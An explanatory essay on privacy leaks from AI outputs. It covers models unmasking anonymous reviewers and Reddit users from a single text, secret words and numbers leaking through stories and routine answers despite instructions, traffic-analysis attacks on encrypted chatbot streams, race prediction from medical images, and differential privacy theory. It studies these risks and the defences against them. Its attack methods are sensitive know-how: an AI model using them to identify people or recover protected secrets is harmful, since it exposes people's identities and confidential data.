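Using this formula, the researchers estimate that an attacker could keep 90% precision and still find about 9% of the people who had a match, even if only one target in 10,000 had one. The estimate is uncertain because, at that precision, the attacker could wrongly name only about one in a million people without a match, and the test included just 5,000 such people. Even if the test produced no mistakes among them, the true error rate could still be hundreds of times too high.

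### One text, no search and no list of candidates

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (November 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave a model a single text and asked who wrote it. The model had neither the agent's web access nor the four-stage system's set of candidates. It also had no samples of anyone's writing, so it could rely only on the text and on what it had learned in training.

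Their largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Such conferences keep reviewers anonymous so they can criticise freely. Nobody had published these reviews or their writers' names, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Hal Daumé III, a co-author who had helped run the conference's programme, carried out the test with ethics approval and did not share the reviews with the other authors.

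Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55.4% of the reviews, or about 8,400 of them. This counts names with abbreviated first names or missing middle names as correct; with exact matching, the figure is 50.1%. A random pick from the list of reviewers would be right about once in 3,342 tries. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model from September, reached 48.8%, and the openly available DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached only 5.4%.

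The researchers who had submitted the papers received these reviews in 2020. To keep reviewers anonymous, the organisers relied on most of these researchers not recognising the writer. Anyone who kept a review can now ask a model who wrote it.

Desai and colleagues also tested the models on texts that people published after Opus 5.5 came out, including 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words from 32 subreddits. Fable 5.2 gave the exact username for 31% of the comments, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, which was less than two months older. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of the comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one for questions about anthropology. It also named the reviewer for 78% of 90 signed reviews from *Nature* journals.

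Models might reach such results by guessing who works on a topic, so the researchers tested how often Opus 5.5 could identify people from the topic alone. It identified a reviewer 2.0% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28.4% of the time from the review itself. The topic was more useful for identifying the authors of research papers. In a small set of 34 papers, the model could name one of the authors for 53% from the title and abstract, and for 76% from the full text.

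The models' explanations suggest that they identify people by combining clues. In one review, the writer mentions being "primarily a wellbeing researcher", takes a specialist's view of whether economic growth makes people happier, and uses British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. Many people fit each clue, but very few fit all of them, and Fable 5.2 named the right person. Other reviewers are easier to identify because they cite their own papers. In a set of 1,559 published reviews, 106 contained such a citation. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited themselves and 17% of those who did not. The researchers did not run these checks on the ICML reviews, which would have required new ethics approval, so some of the 55% may come from self-citation or topic.

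### Writers the model does not know

The models are much less successful at identifying people who have published little. Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate, from 0 to 3, how familiar it was with a person, given only the name or username. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and none of the reviews by people it rated 0.

Measures that do not depend on the model's own rating show the same pattern. Fable 5.2 identified 2% of comments by Reddit users who had posted nothing in a given subreddit over twelve months, 13% by users with up to 50 posts, and 69% by users with more than 500. It identified 4% of short stories and novel excerpts by writers without a profile on the book site Goodreads, and all of those by writers with more than 10,000 ratings there. Opus 5.5 identified no texts by the Reddit users with no posts or the writers without a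 Goodreads profile.

The overall percentages are therefore a poor guide to any one person's risk. The comments that Fable 5.2 identified came from just 26% of the Reddit users in the sample, because the most active users are easier to identify and supplied more of the comments. The ICML figure is for researchers, most of whom have published papers under their own names.

An attacker also needs to know which of a model's answers to trust. Each answer came with the model's own confidence estimate. Fable 5.2 was underconfident on the public texts, with an average confidence of 17% and an accuracy of 27%. Its confidence was at least 25% for a quarter of the texts, and 87% of those answers were right. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong with a confidence of at least 80%. An attacker with many texts could therefore keep only the confident answers. This would not work with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash,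 which had an average confidence of 43% and an accuracy of 5%.

The same model can also look much safer in one setting than in another. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258. Through the programming interface that other software uses, this happened only 14 times. A tester who used only Claude Code would have underestimated how much the model can infer.

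### Knowledge and computation in one observer

One experiment in this study comes close to separating two parts of the observer, what it knows and what it can compute. The researchers took 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, grouped the accounts by how familiar the model said they were, and varied its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it works through before answering. Desai and colleagues report these accuracies for Fable 5.2:

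| Familiarity with the account | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 85% |
| Very familiar | 88% | 89% |

With the same model at the same low effort, accuracy rises from 0% to 88% down the column as the writers become more familiar to the model. Across the second row, for accounts the model knows only a little, more reasoning raises accuracy almost fivefold. The exact size of that gain is uncertain because the row covers only 19 accounts and the paper elsewhere gives its top figure as 44%. More reasoning makes almost no difference for very familiar accounts, which the model recognises at once, and little for unfamiliar ones, where it has almost nothing to reason from.

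The two parts are also hard to separate in a language model. The researchers compare the effect to what happens with factual questions, where reasoning helps models most with rare facts that they have learned only weakly. If the comparison holds, extra computation partly helps the model retrieve knowledge it already has. A safety check run at low effort would then miss some of what the model knows as well as some of what it can work out.

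The risk of posting a new text therefore depends heavily on what the writer has posted before. Two people could post equally bland comments, and the model might recognise only the one with years of posts in its training data. Deleting those old posts would not reduce the risk from models already trained on them. Rewriting a text before posting it helps only partly, as a later section explains.

### What people expect a model to infer

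People who write under a pseudonym also design an informational boundary with an assumed observer in mind. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 adults in the United States what a language model could infer from short texts. Each participant read four texts, and from each text a model could infer one of the eight attributes Staab and colleagues had used. Participants did not know which one, and rated every attribute on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

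The researchers counted an attribute as spotted if the participant chose one of the two highest ratings, so a participant answering at random would spot 40%. Participants spotted 48% overall, with the best result for location (67%) and the worst for occupation (21%). A model can infer that the writer of one text about turning 30 drives a taxi, because the text mentions that "folks respected me driving them around more".

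Only 8% of the participants spotted all four attributes, and 14% spotted none, about what random answering would produce. Many also expected inferences that the texts did not support. They were therefore poor at telling which details were revealing, which is a different problem from trusting the model too much or too little. Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

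The texts in Wang and colleagues' survey were synthetic, and participants may read their own messages differently. Participants also knew they were looking for hidden clues, which may have made them more alert than they are in everyday use. The survey dates from mid-2025 and asked only about attributes, so it didn't measure how many people expect a model to recognise them by name from a single comment.

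### Cheaper than people, or better?

Lermen and colleagues suggest that models threaten pseudonyms mainly by reducing the time it takes to unmask people. They argue that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues, but would need hours where the agent needs minutes. A writer's mention of a hook turn fits this reading, because anyone can look up where drivers make one. On this view, the observer the designer had in mind could always have made the inference, and the designer relied on nobody spending the time to do it.

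Lower cost alone would be enough to break many boundaries. Few people have an enemy who would spend days on their old forum posts, but at $1 to $4 per profile, an attacker can try thousands of people without a reason to suspect any of them. At that scale, lower cost starts to become hard to distinguish from greater capability, because no investigator could read the posts of 89,000 forum users to find 987 of them, even if they could manage each single match.

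The evidence that models mainly lower the cost of inferences people could already make is weaker than it looks. Staab and colleagues scored models against human judgements, so they would have missed most cases in which a model inferred more than the labellers did. The Hacker News tests avoided this problem by taking the right answers from users' own links, but their tasks resembled what investigators already do when they use a search engine or sort through a set of candidates.

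The single-text results are much harder to explain as human-level work done at lower cost. Fable 5.2 recognised machine learning researchers, C++ programmers and fiction writers without looking anything up. Someone who knew the writer could probably have made many of these identifications, since a close colleague may know a reviewer's favourite objections. But it is hard to imagine one reader who knows the habits of thousands of reviewers and also of strangers on dozens of forums. The model very probably exceeds any individual human observer, at least in breadth.

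That is the relevant comparison for a boundary like the one around peer review. The organisers know that a colleague might recognise a reviewer, and they accept that risk because most readers are not close colleagues. A model gives any reader some of the knowledge that only colleagues used to have. The rise from 17% to 31% on Reddit within two months suggests that estimates of a model's ability soon go out of date.

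People still have the advantage with writers who have published little. A friend may recognise an unsigned letter from someone whose writing is unfamiliar to Fable 5.2, so a boundary that stops the model may not stop the friend. It is less clear how people and models compare on writers familiar to both, because Desai and colleagues compare models only with one another. A useful next test would give experienced researchers the same anonymous reviews, first without a search engine and then with one, and count how many reviewers they could name.

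## What do AI models recover from other outputs that were judged harmless?

The outputs in this section come from systems that someone had a reason to consider safe, unlike pseudonymous comments, which people rarely have checked for clues to their identity. The reason is either that the text does not contain the secret, that encryption hides the message, or that experts cannot see the fact in the image. Each reason depends on the observer having particular limits.

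### A secret word behind a story

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave language models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. None of the stories contained the word, so a designer who assumed that observers would search only for the word itself would have judged every story harmless.

Another model, by default a copy of the writer, then read each story and had up to 20 rounds to name the word. Across seven models, the guesser named it in 45 of 210 attempts. It did best with stories by Claude Opus 4.6, succeeding in 14 of 30. When the secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens, and the guesser named the word in one round.

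Naming the exact word is hard, so Holtzman and West also used a two-choice test. The guesser saw two stories by the same model, written with different secret words, and had to pick the one that matched a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They showed every pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick the first story whatever it contains.

This test used two instructions for the writer. The milder one was not to reveal the secret word, and the stronger one was to avoid any theme, image or word associated with it. The last column below shows how often an observer would be right if it reversed every answer it gave under the stronger instruction.

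| Writer | Milder instruction | Stronger instruction | Stronger, answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 91.2% |

Under the stronger instruction, most models chose subjects conspicuously far from the secret. Opus 4.6, hiding "patience", wrote about a man who throws a plate at the wall and speeds off in his car. A guesser looking for traces of patience picks the other story so often that an observer who expects avoidance can identify the right one by reversing the guess.

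The size of this effect is clearer in bits. If an answer to a fair two-way choice is right with probability p, it carries 1 − h(p) bits, where

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For GPT-5.4, the guesser's answer carried about 0.02 bits under the milder instruction and 0.57 bits under the stronger one.

In the two-choice test, the stronger instruction made the word easier to find for four of the seven models: Sonnet, Grok, Gemini and GPT-5.4. It made the word slightly harder to find for Llama and Opus, and it brought accuracy for DeepSeek close to chance. But it cut the number of times the guesser named the exact word from 45 to 2. It therefore protects well against an observer who has no idea what the word might be, but it can help one who has two candidates and knows how the model behaves.

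An observer who reads several stories may learn even more. Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet 4.6 used a lighthouse setting in at least 10 of its 15 stories whatever the word, except when the word was "lighthouse". It then wrote about a hospital waiting room instead.

Short jokes leaked nothing that the test could detect, with scores between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, and an output that stays the same whatever the secret is satisfies noninterference. Jokes with a setup of several paragraphs leaked for some models, with scores of 72% for Sonnet and 70% for DeepSeek. Five-paragraph essays were nearly as long as the stories, but only Llama's clearly leaked, so length alone does not explain the leaks. Holtzman and West suggest that open-ended writing leaks because it requires many choices of setting, character and image, each of which the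 secret can influence.

Searching the stories for the literal word underestimated how well an observer could infer it. A better reader can also infer more from the same text. Opus matched 87% of DeepSeek's stories to the right word, while DeepSeek itself matched 78%. Holtzman and West did not formally test human readers, who might also do well.

Larger models leaked more in the two model families compared. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leak, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. If each model read its own stories, as was the default, the small ones may have scored low partly because they were poor at reading them.

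The most successful remedy tested was to give the writer a decoy, a different word to focus on. With Llama, detection of the real secret fell to 51%, while detection of the decoy rose to 71%. The decoy hardly worked with Sonnet, and nobody has tested this remedy on realistic secrets.

### A secret number behind routine answers

A story can reveal a secret word in many ways. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a secret number could also leak through routine answers, such as a list of random numbers. They put the number in the context of eight models (the text a model can see when it answers) and told the models to keep it private. All eight refused every direct request to reveal it.

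Existing privacy benchmarks would count this as a success, because their judge checks whether a reply states, paraphrases or directly implies the secret. Fairoze and colleagues instead trained a decoder, a small language model that learns from examples how a particular model's answers vary with its secret.

For two-digit secrets, the decoder recovered the whole number every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, it recovered 82% from Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 82% is for Opus alone, with the requests and decoder that worked best, although the paper's summary mentions it alongside all eight models. For two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, the decoder never did better than chance on secrets of four or more digits.

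Fairoze and colleagues propose that models leak the secret number by avoiding it. Suppose a model never writes 42 but otherwise picks evenly from the numbers 00 to 99. In a list of 20 numbers, any other number has about an 82% chance of being absent (0.99²⁰), so the absence of 42 means little. In a list of 1,000, that chance falls to about 1 in 23,000, so the absence of 42 reveals that it is the secret number.

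Real models only partly avoid their secret numbers, and they produce some other numbers more often than others, so the decoder needs training. Opus 4.6 produced its two-digit secret about 37% as often as uniform random choice would. When the context also contained other numbers of the same length that the model had not been told to protect, the decoder recovered only the protected one.

Avoidance probably doesn't explain everything. In another test, the researchers collected replies to real users' prompts and deleted every digit. A decoder still recovered a one-digit secret from Opus 4.6's replies 61% of the time, against 10% by chance, so something in the wording also varied with the secret.

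As with the stories, forceful instructions could increase leaks. When a long formal policy told Opus 4.6 to protect a two-digit secret, the decoder identified 64% of the individual digits. When the model was only told to keep the secret private, the decoder identified 5%, below the 10% expected by chance. The decoder was trained on outputs from a third wording, so one trained on the short instruction might have done better. But Opus 4.6 also avoided the secret number much less under casual wordings, which supports the explanation that forceful wording increased the leak. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under all five wordings.

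In their summary, Fairoze and colleagues also conclude that more capable models leak more. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the leak itself. Across the eight models, those with higher scores on a public leaderboard produced less varied digits, which is only an indirect sign of leakage. Removing either of two particular models makes the relationship statistically insignificant, and the researchers call it suggestive. They also followed one open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, through its training. The decoder's remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret fell from 2.91 bits before the later training stages to 1.37 bits after them.

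Some of the secrets assistants hold are facts about their users. In a further experiment, Opus 4.6 wrote routine texts with some of a user's stored memories in its context. One text was an email to a performance review committee, written when the context included a memory that the user had read two books about adoption. The email did not mention the books, but a trained classifier correctly inferred that the memory was present.

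Such inferences were often wrong. The classifier flagged 64% of the memories that were present, but also 32% of those that were absent. When its threshold was set to give as few false alarms as a judge that looks for explicit mentions, the classifier found 14.0% of the memories that were present, compared with 8.2% for the judge. The test covered only one user profile.

The benchmark judge's main shortcoming is that it lacks information about how this particular model's answers change with the secret. Anyone can get that information by giving the public model secrets of their own. The researchers put the cost for Opus 4.6 at about $134 for two-digit secrets and $5,000 for four-digit ones. The resulting decoder works on any user of that model if the observer knows the secret's length and the instructions single out a particular value.

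Fairoze and colleagues did not test a fix, but they suggest training a model so that its outputs have nearly the same probabilities whatever the protected value is, which is a statistical form of noninterference. A developer could list the possible values of a four-digit code, but nobody has such a list for secrets in ordinary language. A developer could also keep the secret out of the context until a task needs it, but much of an assistant's usefulness comes from having its user's information at hand.

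### Encrypted chatbot traffic

Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as they produce it, so that the user does not have to wait for the whole text. Each piece is often a single token, which is a word or part of a word. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the content of these pieces but not their size:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant.

Anyone who can watch the encrypted connection, such as an internet provider or somebody on the same Wi-Fi network, can often work out how many characters each token has. The designers assumed that an eavesdropper would see nothing useful without the decryption key.

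A language model can use leaked word lengths to help guess the missing words, though someone who had noticed the leak might have thought it harmless. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "She has a ___ and a ___", where the missing nouns have four and five letters. Nearly 800,000 pairs of English nouns fit, but most are improbable, and the model can rank them by likelihood.

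A language model was trained to turn sequences of token lengths back into text. For the first segment of a reply, usually a sentence, 53% of the reconstructions were similar enough in meaning to reveal the topic, and 27% were very close. The paper's summary gives these figures, but for whole replies they fall to 38% and 9%, because assistants' opening sentences are more predictable than the rest.

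Success depended heavily on the observer's training. Given the same sequences, an existing language model without special training succeeded on 0.07% of first segments. A model trained for the task on general web text reached 5%, and one trained on the target assistant's own replies reached 53%. The designers had left out this output, and if they had checked it with an ordinary language model, they would still have underestimated how much it revealed.

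Weiss and colleagues notified the affected companies in February 2024, and most fixed their systems within a month. *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes the fix at Cloudflare, which runs AI models for customers and relays traffic to other providers' models. The company added text of random length to each message. Its engineers reproduced the researchers' examples, but the attack's accuracy varied greatly on other replies and models.

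Encrypted traffic can still leak information when individual token lengths are hidden. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried only to detect a topic, using the whole sequence of packet sizes and arrival times. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of question using the encrypted traffic, and tested them on wordings not used in training.

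The classifiers were scored by AUPRC, which combines precision and recall across all alarm thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing here scores about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Several providers already sent tokens in groups, which made the attack harder but did not stop it.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimate that an eavesdropper could pick out one such conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they project 100% precision while catching 5% to 20% of the target conversations, but they warn that this is an extrapolation. As with deanonymization, precision depends on errors that may be too rare to show up in a test. If the classifier caught 20% of target conversations and wrongly flagged 1 in 4,000 others, its precision would be only about 7%, yet it would have about a 1 in 20 chance of raising no false alarms on the 11,716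 unrelated questions. The experiment shows that the traffic reveals the topic, but not that mass surveillance would work with so few mistakes.

They tried three defences on GPT-4o mini, a model that proved hard to protect:

| Defence | Attacker's score before | Attacker's score after |
|---|---|---|
| Text of random length added to each token | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Five tokens per packet | 98.2% | 94.8% |
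| Fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending five tokens at a time worked much better for most of the other models tested. The fake packets also doubled or tripled the traffic.

OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not answer. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's blog post on the same research, describes the remaining risk on Microsoft's cloud service as no longer practical. McDonald and Bar Or limit that assessment to current attack techniques and say that future ones could change it. The fix therefore assumes a stronger observer than before, but still one with today's classifiers and limited training data. In McDonald and Bar Or's tests, the attack kept improving as they collected more data.

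Later work shows that the problem extends beyond one topic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sorted encrypted conversations into six categories, such as code generation and summarisation, with an average accuracy of 76.7%, compared with about 17% for random guessing. They ran ten open models on their own server, so the result does not show whether the commercial fixes work. They also used only ten prompts per category, so it is unclear how well the method would handle other requests.

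### Recorded race in medical images

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes models that can predict a patient's recorded race from medical images, although radiologists cannot. A hospital that deletes the race field before sharing its X-rays might reasonably ask its radiologists whether the images still reveal race. It would then be assuming that the observer is a radiologist, and the radiologists would underestimate what a model can compute from the same pixels.

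The cause of a prediction determines where else it would work and what somebody would have to remove to stop it. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) tested models on ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, which is less surprising because the heart changes with age and differs between the sexes in known ways. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well to other institutions.

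The study's experiments suggest that the models predicted race indirectly, through confounders. A confounder here is a characteristic visible in the image that is more common in one recorded group than another. Suppose a visible condition is twice as common among one hospital's Black patients as among its other patients. By Bayes' rule, seeing it doubles the odds that a patient is recorded as Black. Five independent signs of that strength would multiply the odds by 32, even if none had any biological connection with race.

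If this explanation is right, the model's advantage over the radiologist is partly background knowledge about a particular group of patients. That knowledge wouldn't help with other patients, which would explain the poor results elsewhere. It is less clear that confounders explain the earlier predictions from chest X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, which the same study describes as accurate. Heart ultrasound may contain less of whatever information those models use.

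A confounder is enough to breach confidentiality, because an observer at the same hospital can exploit the association whether or not anyone understands it. The signal also appears in data other than images. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

Deleting the race field therefore does not remove the information from the images, and blocking one confounder may leave others. A hospital could alter the images until a chosen model no longer predicts race, but a different kind of model may still predict it, as Xu and colleagues found with other personal records. Altering an image could also remove signs of disease that a doctor needs.

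### Unlisted outputs and better readers

The chatbot providers had not treated packet sizes and arrival times as revealing. Once someone identifies an output like these as a possible leak, the provider can often change it without changing the answer. If every reply arrived all at once, after the same delay and padded to the same size, its size and timing would reveal nothing about the topic, however capable the observer. Providers have chosen weaker fixes because users would have to wait and the extra data would cost money.

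The stories and the medical images were already on the list, and people had examined them or could have. The observer drew more information from the same material. A designer would find this leak harder to remove, because the features that reveal the secret may also help make the story coherent or the image useful.

With the secret numbers, the benchmark judge could see each answer, but it read one reply at a time, so it could not see how often a model produced a given number. Testing with a more capable judge would not be enough if that judge still read single replies. The tester would also have to give it as many answers as a real observer could collect, along with examples of how the same model behaves when the secret is different.

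## Can a useful output be safe against every observer?

A tester who gives a judge more replies to read must still guess how many a real observer could collect. That guess would be unnecessary if an output could be safe against every observer, regardless of what the observer knew or how well it reasoned. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius set out such a goal for published statistics: access to a database should not teach anyone anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2024) gives a version closer to the original wording, in which a release causes a disclosure if it makes it possible to determine a person's record more accurately than without it.

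The goal is that no observer can conclude more with the output than it could have without it. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, points out that cryptographers adopted a very similar goal for encryption five years later. They call a scheme semantically secure if an eavesdropper can learn nothing about a message from its encrypted form that it couldn't have learned anyway. Encryption can achieve this under reasonable assumptions about what is hard to compute, but Dwork proved that useful statistics cannot meet the corresponding goal. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, gave a fuller account of the proof.

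### Two inches below the average

Dwork and Naor begin with a parable. Suppose a person's exact height is a secret, and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. An observer knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If the observer has no idea how tall Lithuanian women are, this reveals little about Gross. Once the database publishes the average, the observer can subtract two inches to get her exact height.

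Leaving Gross out of the database would not protect her. The publisher was not careless either, since an average over many women is about as harmless as a published statistic can be.

The theorem extends the parable beyond one secret and one statistic. It shows how to construct a fact like the one about Gross for almost any useful release and almost any secret. The fact reveals nothing by itself, but anyone who combines it with the release can learn the secret.

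Here is the construction with two-bit strings. Let the secret y be a patient's blood group, written as 00 for A, 01 for B, 10 for AB and 11 for O. A hospital is about to publish the answers, w, to two yes-or-no questions about all its patients, such as whether most smoke and whether their average age is over 50. Assume outsiders consider the four possible pairs of answers equally likely and unrelated to this patient's blood group.

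Someone who has seen the whole database now writes the observer a note. The writer takes a random-looking string r from the answers, which in this small case can be w itself, and combines it with the secret bit by bit:

z = y XOR r.

If the patient has blood group O (11) and the answers are "yes" and "no" (10), the note reads 01. What it means depends on answers that the observer has not yet seen:

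| If the hospital's answers are | The note 01 means |
|---|---|
| 00 | 01, blood group B |
| 01 | 00, blood group A |
| 10 | 11, blood group O |
| 11 | 10, blood group AB |

As with the XOR of two coin tosses, the observer learns nothing about the patient's blood group from the note alone, because all four strings are equally likely whatever the blood group is. When the hospital publishes 10, the observer computes 01 XOR 10 = 11 and knows the blood group.

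### The general theorem and its assumptions

Real statistics are partly predictable, so they cannot serve directly as r. Dwork and Naor therefore use a randomness extractor, a function that condenses a long, partly predictable string into a shorter one that is almost perfectly random. The extractor also needs a random seed s, so the note becomes z = (s, y XOR r), where r is the extractor's output from w and s. An observer who has the note and reads the release can recompute r and use it to recover y.

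The proof rests on three assumptions. The answers must be hard to guess: for a secret of ℓ bits, no single set of answers may have a probability above 2^−(3ℓ + Υ), where Υ is a safety margin. The database must contain a secret of that length, except with some small probability γ. Finally, the release must offer some protection to begin with, so that an observer without the note succeeds with probability at most μ. Let η measure how far r is from perfectly random. Then the observer's chance of learning the secret from the note and the release together exceeds its chance from the note alone by at least

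1 − (γ + μ + η + 2^−ℓ).

For a 20-bit secret, with γ, μ and η at 1% each, the difference is 97 percentage points. The answers then need about 73 bits of unpredictability, 60 for the secret and 13 for the margin. A table of 30 figures has enough if nobody has a better than 1 in 8 chance of guessing any one figure, even after seeing the others.

Adding noise to the figures does not help if they remain useful. If the observer will get most of the answers right but not all, the writer can include information in the note for correcting the errors. The figures then have to be unpredictable enough to offset what this extra information reveals about them. Limits on computing power don't help either, because writing and reading the note takes little computation once the writer has found a secret in the database.

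The theorem does not apply to a publisher who releases nothing or pure noise. In Dwork and Naor's words, "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Encryption can meet its version of the goal because the recipient has a key and the eavesdropper is supposed to get nothing useful. With published statistics, no key can separate the two, because the intended reader is also the observer who must not learn private information.

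### How contrived is the observer?

Dwork and Naor concede that they have shown only that "a single, arguably contrived, adversary" exists. The note has to come from someone who knows both the secret and the forthcoming answers, and that person could tell the observer the secret directly. Dwork and Naor conclude that publishers have to address what observers already know, not that publishers should give up on limiting disclosure.

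A language model trained on much of the public web makes the observer look less contrived in one respect. People often describe themselves and others by comparison: they earn a bit less than the average nurse, live in the second-poorest district of a city, or were the only one in their year to fail an exam. Each remark is vague until somebody publishes the matching statistic. A human reader would have to know the remark, find the statistic and notice that they fit together. A model may have been trained on millions of such remarks, and an agent with a search tool can check new statistics against them with little effort. The publisher has no way to list what the model was trained on.

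But the theorem guarantees a suitable note only because the note's writer can look at the database and tailor the note to one secret. Nobody wrote the web for that purpose, so for any given release and person, the matching remark may not exist, or may be a joke, out of date or wrong. The models' failure to recognise people who had published little suggests that the web's coverage is also very uneven.

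The information in a model also tends to be useful by itself. The theorem's note reveals nothing before the release, so the whole disclosure is attributed to the release. If a model can already estimate someone's income from their job and city, a new table of salaries may only make the estimate more accurate, and under Dalenius's goal only that improvement counts as disclosure. Large models make it much more likely that some harmful background knowledge exists somewhere, especially about people who have written a lot, but the theorem still covers only the worst case and doesn't estimate how often it occurs.

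### No free lunch

*No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, 2011) proves a second impossibility result without using the note. It assumes the observer has only a belief about how the data were generated.

Suppose an observer knows that a very infectious disease either infected all 200 workers at a factory or never reached it, and considers the two equally likely. The observer therefore gives each worker a 50% chance of having been ill. The health office then publishes the number of cases, with a little noise added to protect individuals. Whether the figure is 198 or 3, the observer now knows whether each worker was ill, without needing a fact about anyone in particular.

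In the general argument, which has the same structure, a release is useful enough to tell two possible databases apart almost every time, and a yes-or-no secret has a different answer in each. If the observer knows that the true database is equally likely to be either one, they start with even odds on the secret and are almost certain of the answer after seeing the release. Kifer and Machanavajjhala conclude that nobody can provide both privacy and useful results without assuming something about how the data arise.

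This is harder to dismiss as contrived than the note. The factory is an extreme case, but members of a household infect one another, and relatives share genes. An observer needs only ordinary background knowledge to understand such connections.

### What differential privacy promises

Because Dalenius's goal is impossible, Dwork and Frank McSherry changed the baseline. They compared releases computed with and without one person's record, rather than what an observer knows before and after a release. If any given output is almost equally likely in both cases, little of what the observer learns can be due to that person's participation.

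Let K be a procedure that computes an output from a database with some randomness, and let D₁ and D₂ be any two databases that are identical except that one of them contains one additional record. K is *ε-differentially private* if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72. Dwork and Naor give the example of an insurer who consults the database before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross. If the insurer would refuse her with 10% probability when her record is absent, the probability is at most about 27% when it is present. A smaller ε gives a tighter limit, and at ε = 0 her record has no influence.

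To publish a count of patients with some disease in this way, a hospital can add Laplace noise, a random number x with probability density proportional to e^−|x|. Adding or removing one patient changes the true count by at most 1, so the noise needed to produce a given published figure also changes by at most 1, and the probability density of that noise changes by a factor of at most e. The noise has an average size of 1, so a count of 10,000 stays almost exact.

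Suppose an observer knows the record of every patient but one. The true count is one of two consecutive numbers, depending on whether the last patient has the disease. By Bayes' rule, the published figure multiplies the observer's odds that this patient has the disease by at most 2.72. A belief of 1% can rise to at most 2.7%, 50% to 73%, and 90% to 96%.

The limit holds for any amount of computing power, because any calculation on the published figure only sorts the possible figures into sets, and the definition already covers every set. A far better model ten years from now could be used to learn no more about the last patient from this figure than an observer could today. This improves on the guarantees for weak observers, where a third party who computed an XOR could turn a harmless output into a revealing one.

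The guarantee weakens with repetition. If the hospital publishes a new noisy count every month, each with ε = 1, the total ε for a patient who is in all of them reaches 12 after a year, and the factor grows from 2.72 to about 163,000. Publishers therefore have to limit the total ε across everything they release about the same people.

Differential privacy does not meet Dalenius's goal either. The average height of thousands of Lithuanian women can be released in a way that satisfies the definition and is still accurate to a fraction of an inch, so the observer still learns Gross's height. Dwork and Naor acknowledge this. They promise only that including her data will not cause such a disclosure, and that she could not have prevented it by withholding her data.

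### What it does not promise

Some conclusions about a person come entirely from other people's data. A differentially private study can show that smoking causes cancer, and anyone who knows that a person smokes can raise their estimate of that person's risk. In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang use the term "non-independent reasoning" for learning about one record from others that follow the same pattern. They note that differential privacy assumes such reasoning is not a violation, and investigate how much private information it can disclose.

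Correlated records are a more direct problem, because both people may be in the database. In *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016) imagine Athena and her identical twin Adina, whose records always match. If Athena's record changes, so does Adina's, so the two possible databases differ in two records instead of one. The observer's odds about Athena can therefore change by a factor of e^(2ε). With ε = 1, that factor is about 7.4, which can raise a belief from 50% to 88%. For ten people whose records always match, the factor at the same ε is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which can raise the same belief to 99.995%.

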